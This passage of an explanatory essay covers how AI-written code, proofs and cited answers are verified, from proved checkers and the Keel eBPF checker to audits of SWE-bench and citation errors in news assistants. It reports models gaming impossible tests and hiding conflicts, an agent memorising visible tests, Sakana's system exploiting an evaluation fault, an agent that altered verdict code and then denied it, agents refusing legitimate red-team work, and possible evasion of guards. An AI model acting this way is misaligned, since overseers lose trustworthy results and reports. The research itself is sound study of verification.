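These theorems cover almost any input but specify little about what the libraries should do with it. An image library that turned every picture into a black rectangle would pass, unless one of the assertions checked the picture. The proofs also cover only the code that the fuzz tests call. Lean-zip's main theorem guarantees the right output, but not for files it didn't compress itself. Someone who unpacks files from strangers needs both guarantees. The project went further with the Linux kernel's version of zlib. According to OpenNET, Claude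 proved that it follows RFC 1950, the published description of the zlib format, which a pair of functions that only copied their input would not.

Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, and the proof also covers any runtime included in the compiled program. A proof of this kind for lean-zip's archive reader would have failed until someone dealt with the overflow. Working from compiled code also avoids the risk that an AI proves something about its own inaccurate version of a program. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across servers. Claude returned more or less the model from the original paper on Etcd's algorithm. The model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

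People still have to trust the formal models of the processor and of Linux, which Keles considers a very large trusted base. The PowerPC bugs in CompCert came from a small omission in such a model. The October proofs are for RISC-V processors, while most PCs and servers use x86. The same library compiled for x86 consists of different instructions and needs its own proof. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented what the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 believe is the first published proof to cover a complete x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library built into it.

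## Checkers that are themselves proved correct

Programs that check proofs can themselves be proved correct. Tobias Philipp, of the German security company secunet, did this in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, the November 2026 project in which AI agents write all the code and proofs and a human reviews only the specifications. The agents' main products are checkers for the solvers that security analysts use to search for possible attacks. Because of the proofs, users don't have to trust most of the checkers' code, but they do have to trust whatever checked the proofs.

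### Certificates for "no solution exists"

A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and looks for values that satisfy all of them. If the conditions describe an attack and the solver finds a solution, anyone can test it. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no attack exists, there is no solution to test, just as no single multiplication proves that 8053 is prime.

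Each condition, or clause, is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Philipp gives an example with two variables and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not-y
3. not-x or y
4. not-x or not-y

No values of x and y satisfy all four. Here someone could try all four combinations, but 300 variables have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A certificate gives an argument instead. Each step adds a clause that follows from the earlier ones, with a hint that lists the clauses needed to show this. In a format called LRAT, two steps are enough for the example:

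- Step 5 adds the clause "x", with the hint 1, 2. Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, which makes clause 2 false. So x must be true.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 is false. The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can satisfy it, and the original four clauses have no solution.

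The hint lists the clauses in the order the checker should use them, so the checker doesn't have to search. In each clause before the last, every alternative except one is already false, so the checker makes the remaining one true. The last clause must be entirely false, or the checker rejects the step. An older format, DRAT, has no hints, so its checkers have to find the useful clauses themselves. An LRAT checker can be much simpler, which makes it easier to prove correct.

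The agents also built checkers for two other kinds of solver. SMT solvers, such as z3, handle numbers and other data as well as true-or-false variables. Answer-set solvers, such as clingo, find solutions to a set of rules and can look for the best one by a given measure. A claim that a solution is the best also needs a certificate, because it means that no better solution exists.

### One specification, two checkers

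For each format, the agents (mostly copies of Claude Opus 5.5) write a specification in the proof assistant Isabelle. They add a simple checker and a proof that the checker accepts a certificate only if the solver's claim is true. Isabelle then converts the checker into an executable program. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and prove it correct with the tool Verus. If the user runs both programs, a false certificate gets through only if both wrongly accept it. The format for bit-level and floating-point arithmetic has only the Isabelle checker.

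Verus cannot read Isabelle, so the agents translate the specification line by line into a form Verus can use. A human reviews the translation and tests compare the two checkers, but nobody has proved that the translation matches the original.

After review, the specification is frozen, and a guard program blocks the agents from editing it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem but cannot weaken the theorem. The specifications require only that accepted claims be true, so a checker that rejected every certificate would satisfy them, as would one with a hidden trigger for rejecting valid certificates. Philipp relies on tests and human review to rule these out.

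Each product comes with a trust manifest, a list of everything that could make a "certified" verdict wrong. For the checkers, the list includes the Isabelle kernel, several compilers, the part of Verus that translates Rust code, the specifications, and the code that reads input and prints verdicts. The human reviews about 5,100 lines of specifications, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The manifest also includes about 8,500 lines of mostly unproved code that reads files and prints results, which no human has read.

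Philipp considers this acceptable because the manifest names that code and the agents have tested it heavily, usually by comparing two separately written versions. One of the file parsers has no second version. When a reviewer planted 18 mistakes in it, the agents' original tests missed 15, including three that could have led to false acceptances. The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

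### Taking z3 out of the trusted base

Verus relies on the solver z3 rather than checking proofs itself. It turns a program and its specification into queries for z3, and accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. The proofs of the fast checkers therefore depended on z3, although the checkers were supposed to remove the need to trust solvers such as z3.

To remove this dependence, the agents modified z3 to write certificates and checked its answers to all 3,726 queries that Verus generated for 20 packages of Rust code, including the three fast checkers. Every answer passed. The fast SMT checker helped to certify the proof of its own correctness, and a faulty checker might approve a faulty proof. But the Isabelle version, whose proof does not involve Verus or z3, accepted the same certificates for 3,710 of the queries, and another Isabelle checker handled the remaining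 16, so the results ultimately depend on trust in Isabelle.

These packages were the checkers, examples from a tutorial of Philipp's, and small programs that an agent had written to explore Verus, so a perfect score on them does not predict how the system would do on other people's code. The result for answer-set solvers is broader, though it also uses the problems that guided development. Of the 15,693 runs that tried to produce a proof, both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

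A certificate shows that z3 answered a query correctly, but not that Verus generated the right query. Philipp knows of three bugs in this version of Verus that let someone "prove" a false claim about a program. In each case, Verus sends z3 a query whose correct answer is "unsatisfiable", and the checkers certify that answer. The fast checkers don't use the Rust features that trigger these bugs.

### Faults in older checkers and solvers

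While testing their own checkers, the agents found soundness faults in three existing proof checkers and five solvers. All three checkers had accepted "proofs" that solvable problems had no solution. One did not check that the clauses in a hint led to a contradiction, and another misread numbers that began with a zero. People use such checkers so that they don't have to trust a solver, but these faults show that simplicity alone does not make a checker reliable.

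Four of the solvers, including z3 and clasp (the part of clingo that searches for solutions), sometimes reported that a solvable problem had no solution. The fifth, Sundance, produced a valid proof of the wrong result because it ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. The new LRAT checker correctly accepts Sundance's proof, because the proof refutes the clauses that Sundance wrote. To catch this error, a checker has to read the user's original problem, as the project's SMT checkers do. Philipp reported most of the faults on 18 November, and within three days the developers of clasp and z3 had fixed most of theirs.

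### Six leaks and one family of models

Philipp also tested whether a dishonest agent could get a false result approved. The first plan was to have AI agents attack the system, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. One had already changed the code that prints verdicts, but wrote in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp then planted a fixed list of defects instead.

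The proved LRAT checker rejected all five false certificates in the test. The ordinary software and procedures around the checkers had six gaps. The guard on frozen specifications missed some ways of editing a file, and the tool that searches for unproved assumptions missed two ways of hiding one. Nothing detected tests that could never fail. No rule required agents to run the check on Verus's questions; they had run it only because their instructions told them to. Someone could also make a checker print "verified" after it had rejected a certificate.

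The agents closed all six leaks, but rerunning the same attacks shows only that those attacks no longer work. The guards still run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

Reviewers found a more serious hole while the agents were modeling how Verus translates programs into questions for z3. The model needed six reviews, and four of them found errors, although the agents' own software reported complete success every time. In the fourth, a reviewer built a file that two of the programs read differently, and the system certified a false result. Philipp calls this the strongest evidence for the design, since only an outside reviewer with a specific counterexample found the hole.

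But the agents that write and review this work all use models of one family, and nearly all use the same model. Philipp calls the reviews "independent" because the agents work separately and cannot see one another's output, but acknowledges that this "does not make their errors independent". This matters less for proofs, which Isabelle and Verus check in different ways, than for specifications, parsers and reviews, where several copies of a model might overlook the same mistake. The fourth review shows that reviewers sometimes catch such mistakes, but nobody can count the ones that they all missed. Philipp suggests using a second family of models for one member of each pair.

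### A proved checker inside Linux

In some settings, attackers can submit certificates directly. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel (the core of the operating system, not a proof kernel). A built-in analyser rejects any program that it cannot show to be safe, including many safe ones. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes twice to an 800-byte area of memory. If the first write takes n bytes, the second starts at byte n and is at most 800 − n bytes long, so it never goes past byte 800. The analyser records only that the starting point and the length are each between 0 and 800, so it concludes that the second write could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

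An earlier system, BCF, lets the user supply a certificate that the unsafe case is impossible, and a checker inside Linux accepts or rejects it. A single bug in that checker could compromise the whole computer. While writing a formal version of the checker, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in about 5,000 lines of C. The checker accepted some kinds of step without checking them, and these made up 7.2 per cent of the steps in the certificates from BCF's own evaluation.

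Another bug was a rule for comparing products that holds for whole numbers but not for fixed-size computer numbers. Under the rule, if *a* is positive and *y* × *a* is less than *x* × *a*, then *y* is less than *x*. But signed 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0 × 2 even though 64 is not less than 0. Cai and colleagues found the mistake when they could not prove the rule. They then used it to build a certificate that BCF's checker would accept for any program.

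Their replacement, Keel, has a specification in Lean and about 6,600 lines of C. A proof in Lean shows that the C program accepts a certificate only if the unsafe case is impossible. It also shows that the program never misuses memory and that its running time grows at most in proportion to its input size. AI models helped write the proofs. On 1,588 files of real eBPF code, Linux reached the same verdicts with Keel as with BCF's checker, and Keel checked the certificates 1.3 times faster.

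Users still have to trust the analyser that states what the certificate must prove, the formal models of C and of the Linux functions that Keel calls, a 268-line program that writes out the C code, and the C compiler. Cai and colleagues list these components but not Lean's kernel, which checked the proofs. A soundness bug like the one behind the false Collatz disproof could in principle have let through a false theorem about Keel.

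### Candle and lean4lean

Proof assistants can have correctness proofs too. HOL Light is a good candidate because its trusted core is only about 400 lines of code in the OCaml language, according to *FASiM* (2020). But HOL Light's users must also trust OCaml, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two OCaml features that someone could use to get around even a perfect kernel. One bypasses the type system that protects theorems. The other allows changes to existing text, so someone could prove a theorem and then edit what it states.

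In *Candle*, Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar rebuilt HOL Light on CakeML, a related language whose compiler has been proved correct. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the result is a guarantee that every theorem exported by the machine code is valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. Candle's proof that the executable is sound goes further than diverse double-compiling, which can show that an executable matches its source code.

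The guarantee applies only to theorems that Candle's kernel sends through a special output channel. Other code may print text that looks like a theorem, and users can edit the C function that passes the channel's output to the screen. The proof was checked in another proof assistant, HOL4, so users have to trust HOL4 too.

The proof for lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's Lean checker, is less complete. The published version of *Lean4Lean* reports proofs for the main type-checking functions. They still don't cover inductive types or a function every usable kernel needs, the one that adds a new theorem to those already accepted.

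The unfinished work has already exposed two errors. The first was in Lean, which saves time by storing some facts about each expression in a compact number. Carneiro could not prove that this worked, and found that the calculation could overflow for an extremely deep expression. Lean reported an error but then carried on with the value 0, which wrongly marked the expression as containing no variables. In one version of the bug, an expression nested about 17 million levels deep led to a contradiction. The second error was in Carneiro's earlier proof about Lean's theory, so several results that had been theorems are now conjectures. Carneiro still believes them, and other arguments for the theory's soundness do not depend on them.

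Lean's developers fixed the overflow, but their fix leaves the correctness proof relying on what Carneiro calls "an unsound assumption", a statement that is false in Lean's logic. For now, even if Lean accepts the proof, someone also has to check that it uses the assumption only where it does no harm.

Lean4lean closely resembles the official kernel. This makes it a poor independent check on that kernel, but it also makes Lean4lean's correctness proof more informative about the kernel. Carneiro found that most of the bugs and oddities the work uncovered were in both programs.

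### What Gödel's theorem rules out

None of these proofs can show, without any assumptions, that the underlying logic is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. A proof in Lean that Lean's rules never lead to a false statement would imply that they never lead to a proof of False, and therefore that Lean is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, such a proof could exist only if Lean were inconsistent.

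Such a proof would be of little use to a doubter anyway, because an inconsistent system could also prove its own consistency. A compiler with Thompson's Trojan horse passes a test against itself for much the same reason.

Gödel's theorem still allows a proof that a program correctly implements given rules. Such a proof can expose mistakes like the Collatz bug, but it doesn't show whether the rules are sound. Someone could add False as an axiom and still prove that a checker implements the new rules correctly.

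People can also prove a logic consistent by assuming something stronger. *Developments in Formal Proofs* notes that proving higher-order logic sound in higher-order logic requires an added axiom. For Lean, people usually assume a set theory with inaccessible cardinals. Proving the stronger theory consistent would require a still stronger one, so mathematicians stop at theories they have studied for a long time without finding a contradiction.

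Similar limits apply to proving that a checker always finishes. Carneiro thinks such a proof for lean4lean probably can't be carried out within Lean, and some calculations in Lean's theory never end anyway. Lean4lean therefore gives up after 1,000 nested calls to its main functions, a limit high enough for it to check all of mathlib. Giving up can make it reject a valid proof but not accept an invalid one.

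Proving a checker correct doesn't end the regress, because users then have to trust whatever checked that proof. Users of Candle rely on HOL4, another proof assistant, instead of on HOL Light's code. That helps because HOL4 only had to be right about one proof, which people wrote to establish that Candle was sound, while an unproved checker has to be right about every proof submitted to it, including those from an AI that searches for its faults.

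This advantage is smaller when an AI also writes the correctness proof. In Philipp's project, an agent under pressure to finish could exploit a bug in Isabelle's kernel to "prove" a faulty checker correct. A second program could recheck the Isabelle proofs. *Lean4Lean* lists Isabelle among the proof assistants with existing self-verification work, but Philipp's manifest still names the ordinary Isabelle kernel as trusted.

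## Test suites as judges of AI-written code

Very little software comes with a proof of correctness, so when an AI agent fixes a bug, people usually check the fix by running the project's tests. Tests are much easier to write than proofs, but they leave most inputs unchecked. AI companies also use tests in benchmarks that measure how well their models write code. Researchers have repeatedly audited these benchmarks, and the audits are some of the best evidence of how often test suites accept wrong code or reject correct code.

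### How SWE-bench marks a patch

The best-known of these benchmarks, SWE-bench (2023), takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the project's developers later resolved. The AI receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program called the harness then runs tests that the AI has not seen. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while others already pass and should still pass. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

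The developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests can pass a wrong fix or fail a correct one when someone else writes it. Suppose an issue reports that `median([3, 1, 2])` returns 1 instead of 2, because the function takes the middle item without sorting the list first. Patch A sorts the list and returns the item in the middle, which is wrong for lists of even length, where the median is the average of the two middle items. Patch B correctly sorts the list and always averages the two middle items, which are the same item if the list has an odd length.

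| Test | Patch A (wrong) | Patch B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| `median([3, 1, 2])` equals 2 | Pass | Pass |
| `median([3, 1, 2])` prints as "2" | Pass | Fail: prints "2.0" |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` equals 2.5 | Fail: returns 3 | Pass |

If the developers had written only the tests in the top two rows, the harness would accept the wrong patch and reject the right one. Those tests are too thin because none of them uses a list of even length, and over-specific because they require the number to be printed in a format that isn't in the issue.

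### Wrong patches that pass

In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers screen tasks from SWE-bench and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, all from the 30 top-ranked agents, and ran them against stronger tests. Almost 20 per cent of the patches (2,184) failed. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which put it in fifth place.

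The AI model GPT-5 wrote the stronger tests. It looked for lines of code relevant to the fix that its first new tests never ran, and added tests to run them. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and then a test to catch each one. Covering the missed lines raised the number of tasks on which the new tests caught a wrong patch only from 190 to 198, and adding the tests for faulty patches raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking anything that the fault affects. Planting faults to see whether tests detect them is called mutation testing. DeMillo and Lipton described it in 1978 with F. G. Sayward, a year before their paper with Perlis against formal proofs of programs.

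One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The patch had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test tried only text passwords, so it accepted 25 patches that did not convert other passwords, such as whole numbers, into text. The new test rejects those patches. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, so someone could fairly call the new test over-specific. People can disagree about what an issue implies, and therefore about whether a test is too lenient or too demanding.

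Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, the tests required details specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests before counting the failures. They also examined 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed others.

Earlier audits found fewer wrong patches, probably in part because they used weaker tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis of 251 patches from an early agent, which found that 12.75 per cent were wrong but passed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the harness ran only the test files that developers had changed in the original fix. Running all the project's existing tests lowered agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. *UTBoost* (2025) used extra tests and a corrected version of the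 program that reads the test results, and identified 169 wrong patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. Some of the mistakes therefore came from the harness rather than the tests.

### Right patches that fail

OpenAI's 2026 audit covered 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4 per cent). Three experts had reviewed and approved each of these tasks in 2024.

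In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. A patch that does the same job with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another task, the developers fixed three issues at once. Their tests check all three fixes, but the AI sees the description of only one.

These 82 tasks are about 16 per cent of the benchmark. If they are close to impossible to pass fairly, an AI could hardly score more than 84 per cent without help, such as having seen the fixes in training. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent. OpenAI found that every model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, which must have been in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that appears in Django's later release notes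 but not in the issue. A patch recalled from training may work well, so the tests should accept it, but it is poor evidence that the AI could fix a new bug.

The two audits found opposite faults in the same benchmark because Yu and colleagues examined patches that had passed, while OpenAI examined tasks that a model had failed. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections partly cancel out in an agent's overall score, but this does not help someone who wants to know whether a particular patch is right.

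OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Software flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 tasks, or 34 per cent of the total, to be broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports one case in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two. An earlier audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of tasks were unsolvable.

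The company Datacurve measured both kinds of error by running ten AI model configurations on 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and having another AI judge whether each patch worked, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. SWE-bench Pro's tests had accepted 8.5 per cent of the wrong patches and rejected 24 per cent of the right ones. For Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, the figures were 0.3 and 1.1 per cent. Datacurve has an obvious interest in this comparison, and its judge could be wrong too. But there is good reason to expect DeepSWE to do better. The research group Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's tests are hand-written for each task and check what a program does, not how it is written, whereas SWE-bench reuses tests that developers wrote for a different purpose.

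### What maintainers would accept

A project might reject a patch even if it passes good tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether an AI or a person had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

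METR estimated that inconsistency by also giving the maintainers 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of them, so expert review is also a noisy verifier. Some rejections of AI patches were about style or the project's conventions, which tests rarely check. In other cases the maintainers thought the patch did not fix the issue or broke something else. The agents could not respond to comments, as a human contributor would, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the share of AI patches rejected may be lower for current models.

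Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to capture maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task and wrote criteria that go beyond the issue. For example, an agent that fixes a bug in one place should also fix the same mistake elsewhere. A patch that violates an essential criterion scores zero. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5 per cent. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project accepted, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle problems in the original fixes. SWE-bench treats such fixes as correct.

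Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a widely cited ranking of coding agents that dropped SWE-bench Pro in June 2026 and DeepSWE in October. Since November the ranking has combined FrontierCode 2.0 with Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and a set of questions about existing code. OpenAI reported a result on the previous version of Terminal-Bench when it announced GPT-6 Astra. The newer benchmarks use AI models as well as tests. One model marks FrontierCode patches against the maintainers' criteria. Another, Claude Opus 5.5, reviews suspicious attempts for cheating, and it also has the highest score.

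### Gaming the tests

A test that checks too little can pass code that contains an honest mistake, but an AI can also game the tests. The two are hard to tell apart from the results alone, because the code passes in both cases.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) got around this by changing the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so that no program that follows the instructions can pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises primes while a test requires it to reject 7. They told the models to follow the instructions, so every pass was a case of gaming. GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of the tasks in one set made from SWE-bench and 76 per cent in another.

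The rates depended heavily on the conditions. On a set of simpler problems, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent when told to stop and explain any faulty test. Hiding the tests reduced successful gaming to almost nothing, but also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. On one of the SWE-bench sets, letting GPT-5 give up and ask for a human cut its rate of gaming from 54 to 9 per cent, but the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

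Newer models differ even more. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested models on impossible coding tasks in September and October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those 103. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol had never chosen the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. A model's answer about whether it would cheat is therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

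A model that does not cheat on code may still cheat on other work. In *CheatBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did not cheat on any software task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated on 68 per cent of them. But on the mathematics tasks, Opus 5.5 cheated 62 per cent of the time and Astra 90 per cent. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty coding tasks and found that more of the models tended to try gaming the harder tasks. People are also least able to judge the answers to these harder tasks themselves.

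In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI published results that its system had achieved partly by gaming its tests. The system, called the AI CUDA Engineer, writes programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. It produced many versions of a program, checked that each gave the right output, and kept the fastest. Sakana reported that the chosen programs often ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code. Programmers outside the company soon tried them and found that one with a reported 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original.

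Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory. In some cases, the fault let a program avoid the check on its output. A program that skips the calculation finishes very quickly, so a search for the fastest program was likely to find the fault without being designed to cheat. The speed-ups were large enough to be suspicious, just as a five-line proof of a famous conjecture would be.

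### What a sample of inputs can establish

Suppose a program gives the wrong answer on a fraction *q* of the inputs that people will use. If someone tests it on *n* inputs chosen at random from these, the chance that it passes every test is

(1 − *q*)*ⁿ*.

Patch A is wrong for lists of even length. If those make up half of all lists and usually expose the mistake, ten random lists will almost certainly catch it, since the chance that all ten have odd length is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. But if a program fails on only 1 per cent of inputs, 100 random tests will miss the fault 37 per cent of the time, and it takes about 300 tests to bring that down to 5 per cent.

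Programmers usually pick their tests by hand, so this formula is only a rough guide. A good tester does better than chance by trying empty lists and other awkward cases, while a careless one may try only lists of odd length. The formula fails if an AI writes its program to fit tests it can see. A program that stored the expected answers would pass every test and could be wrong on every other input.

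*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks along with tests of individual features, then marked each program with hidden tests that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping records separately, while a hidden test would require both in one query. In one task, an agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the inputs from the visible tests.

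Every model could get close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests differed more. The gap between the two scores also grew with the size of the task, with the 90th-percentile gap rising by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming, but a program written without gaming would also show a gap if its features did not work well together. The gap is therefore better evidence of how much visible tests overstate the quality of large programs.

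A proof, like the one for lean-zip, applies to every input its theorem covers, so a program that looks up stored answers cannot be proved correct unless its table includes all of them. But the theorem needs a general specification. To prove a median function correct, someone has to define the median of any list, while a test needs only a few lists and their medians. Many programs have no complete specification, and some requirements, such as making a web page easy to use, are very hard to state formally.

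### Tests written by the AI being tested

SWE-bench's tests at least come from people who had never seen the AI's patch, but in everyday work an agent may write both the code and its tests. If it assumes the median is the middle item of a sorted list, it may write patch A along with a test that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` equals 3. The code passes because the test repeats the same mistake. The agent's tests can still catch slips, such as failing to sort the list, and detect later changes that alter the result, but they will not reveal that the agent misunderstood the task.

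An AI's tests also don't reliably catch slips. In Philipp's project, they missed most of the mistakes planted in a parser. An AI that sees the code while writing tests may also just record what the code does. GPT-5 could see the developers' fix when it wrote the stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which may be why some of them required details of that fix. That fix was at least a good one, but if an agent tests its own faulty patch in the same way, the tests will require the faults to be present.

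Writing the tests from the issue before any code exists helps, as does having a different AI write them without seeing the code. The tests and the code can still share errors if the issue is ambiguous or the AIs had similar training. Mutation testing can measure whether the tests detect deliberately introduced bugs, but the tests may still contain wrong expected answers. A person can check those answers without reading the code. For example, anyone who knows what a median is can see that a test is wrong if it gives 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

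### Why people keep using tests

Tests are cheap to improve. Yu and colleagues report a cost of $4.98 for each task on which their new tests caught a wrong patch, or about $1,250 for all 251 tasks. People can also read tests. The reviewers who objected to `get_annotation` could point to the line that required it, and another programmer can read that line and disagree.

Tests are usually repeatable, though some give different results on different runs. Yu and colleagues could regrade thousands of old patches without rerunning the agents. A panel of maintainers would have taken far longer, and METR's results suggest that the panel would have contradicted some of the projects' earlier decisions.

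People can also repair a faulty test and keep the rest of the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0, but its developers corrected tests that had rejected valid solutions. Tests that need to run an agent's code now run it in a separate process with restricted rights, much as Comparator does to protect Lean's kernel. Artificial Analysis then used the new tests to regrade the work it had saved from earlier runs.

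Even flawed tests can be informative. If half of an agent's 1,000 patches are right, then at the error rates Datacurve found for SWE-bench Pro, the tests would accept 380 right patches and about 42 wrong ones. This means 90 per cent of the accepted patches would be right, compared with 50 per cent before testing. About a fifth of the rejected patches would also be right, which is a reason to review them before discarding them. These figures assume that the agent submits each patch once and does not game the tests. If it kept trying until something passed, an accepted patch would be less likely to be right.

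## Search results and citations as evidence for AI answers

AI assistants answer questions that no test suite can settle, such as how many people died in an earthquake, by searching the web and attaching links to the pages they used. A link is a kind of certificate, but a weaker one than Pratt's certificates, which prove that a number is prime and which a program can check. A web page proves only that somebody published something, and readers usually have to check the link themselves by opening the page and reading it.

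### From a question to a link

In spring 2025 someone asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, "Should I be worried about the bird flu". Copilot's answer included the statement that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and the source it gave was a BBC article from 2006. The example comes from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Outsiders can't see how Copilot arrived at this answer, but assistants that search the web generally go through five steps:

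1. The assistant turns the question into a search query. The user has to trust that the query asks for what they want to know. A query about bird flu vaccines that doesn't mention a date could easily bring up old news.
2. A search index, which is a stored catalogue of web pages, returns pages that match. The user has to trust that the index contains the pages that matter. Some publishers block the programs that collect pages for AI companies, so the best source may be missing.
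3. A ranking program picks the passages that the model will see. It should prefer relevant, recent and reliable ones, and here it probably ranked an article that was almost 20 years old too highly.
4. The model writes its answer, using the passages and whatever it remembers from training. It should report the passages faithfully. Copilot put old news in the present tense.
5. The assistant attaches a link to each claim. If the software copies the address from the search results, the page probably exists. A model that writes the address itself can invent one.

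All five steps are part of a cited answer's trusted base unless the reader opens the link. Anyone who opened this one could see the date and find the mistake, which would have been much harder without the link.

### Four questions about a citation

A reader who does open a link has to find out up to four things. The examples also come from the EBU and BBC study.

| Question | An answer that failed |
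|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK believable links to pages that did not exist. |
| Does it support the claim? | ChatGPT said that Pope Francis was the first pope from Latin America, and cited Wikipedia's article on the Finnish broadcaster Yle. |
| Is it reliable? | Perplexity based part of an answer about why people hate Tesla on a satirical column, without saying that it was satire. |
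| Is the claim true? | Copilot's BBC article was real and came from a reputable publisher, but the Oxford trial was not under way in 2025. |

A true claim can have a useless citation, as the claim about Francis did. In the same answer, ChatGPT called Francis the current pope, although he had died the month before. A page can also fully support a false claim, just as a valid proof can prove the wrong statement.

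### What 271 journalists found

The EBU and BBC study is one of the largest tests of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. It involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them.

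They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers, such as missing links or links that did not support the claim. Accuracy was next, at 20 per cent. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12 per cent had significant problems with them. Perplexity, for example, altered one quote in an answer about a strike in Birmingham and apparently made up two others.

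The assistants differ greatly, which the totals don't show. The last column below uses the journalists' ratings of general factual accuracy and excludes the separate question about quotes.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

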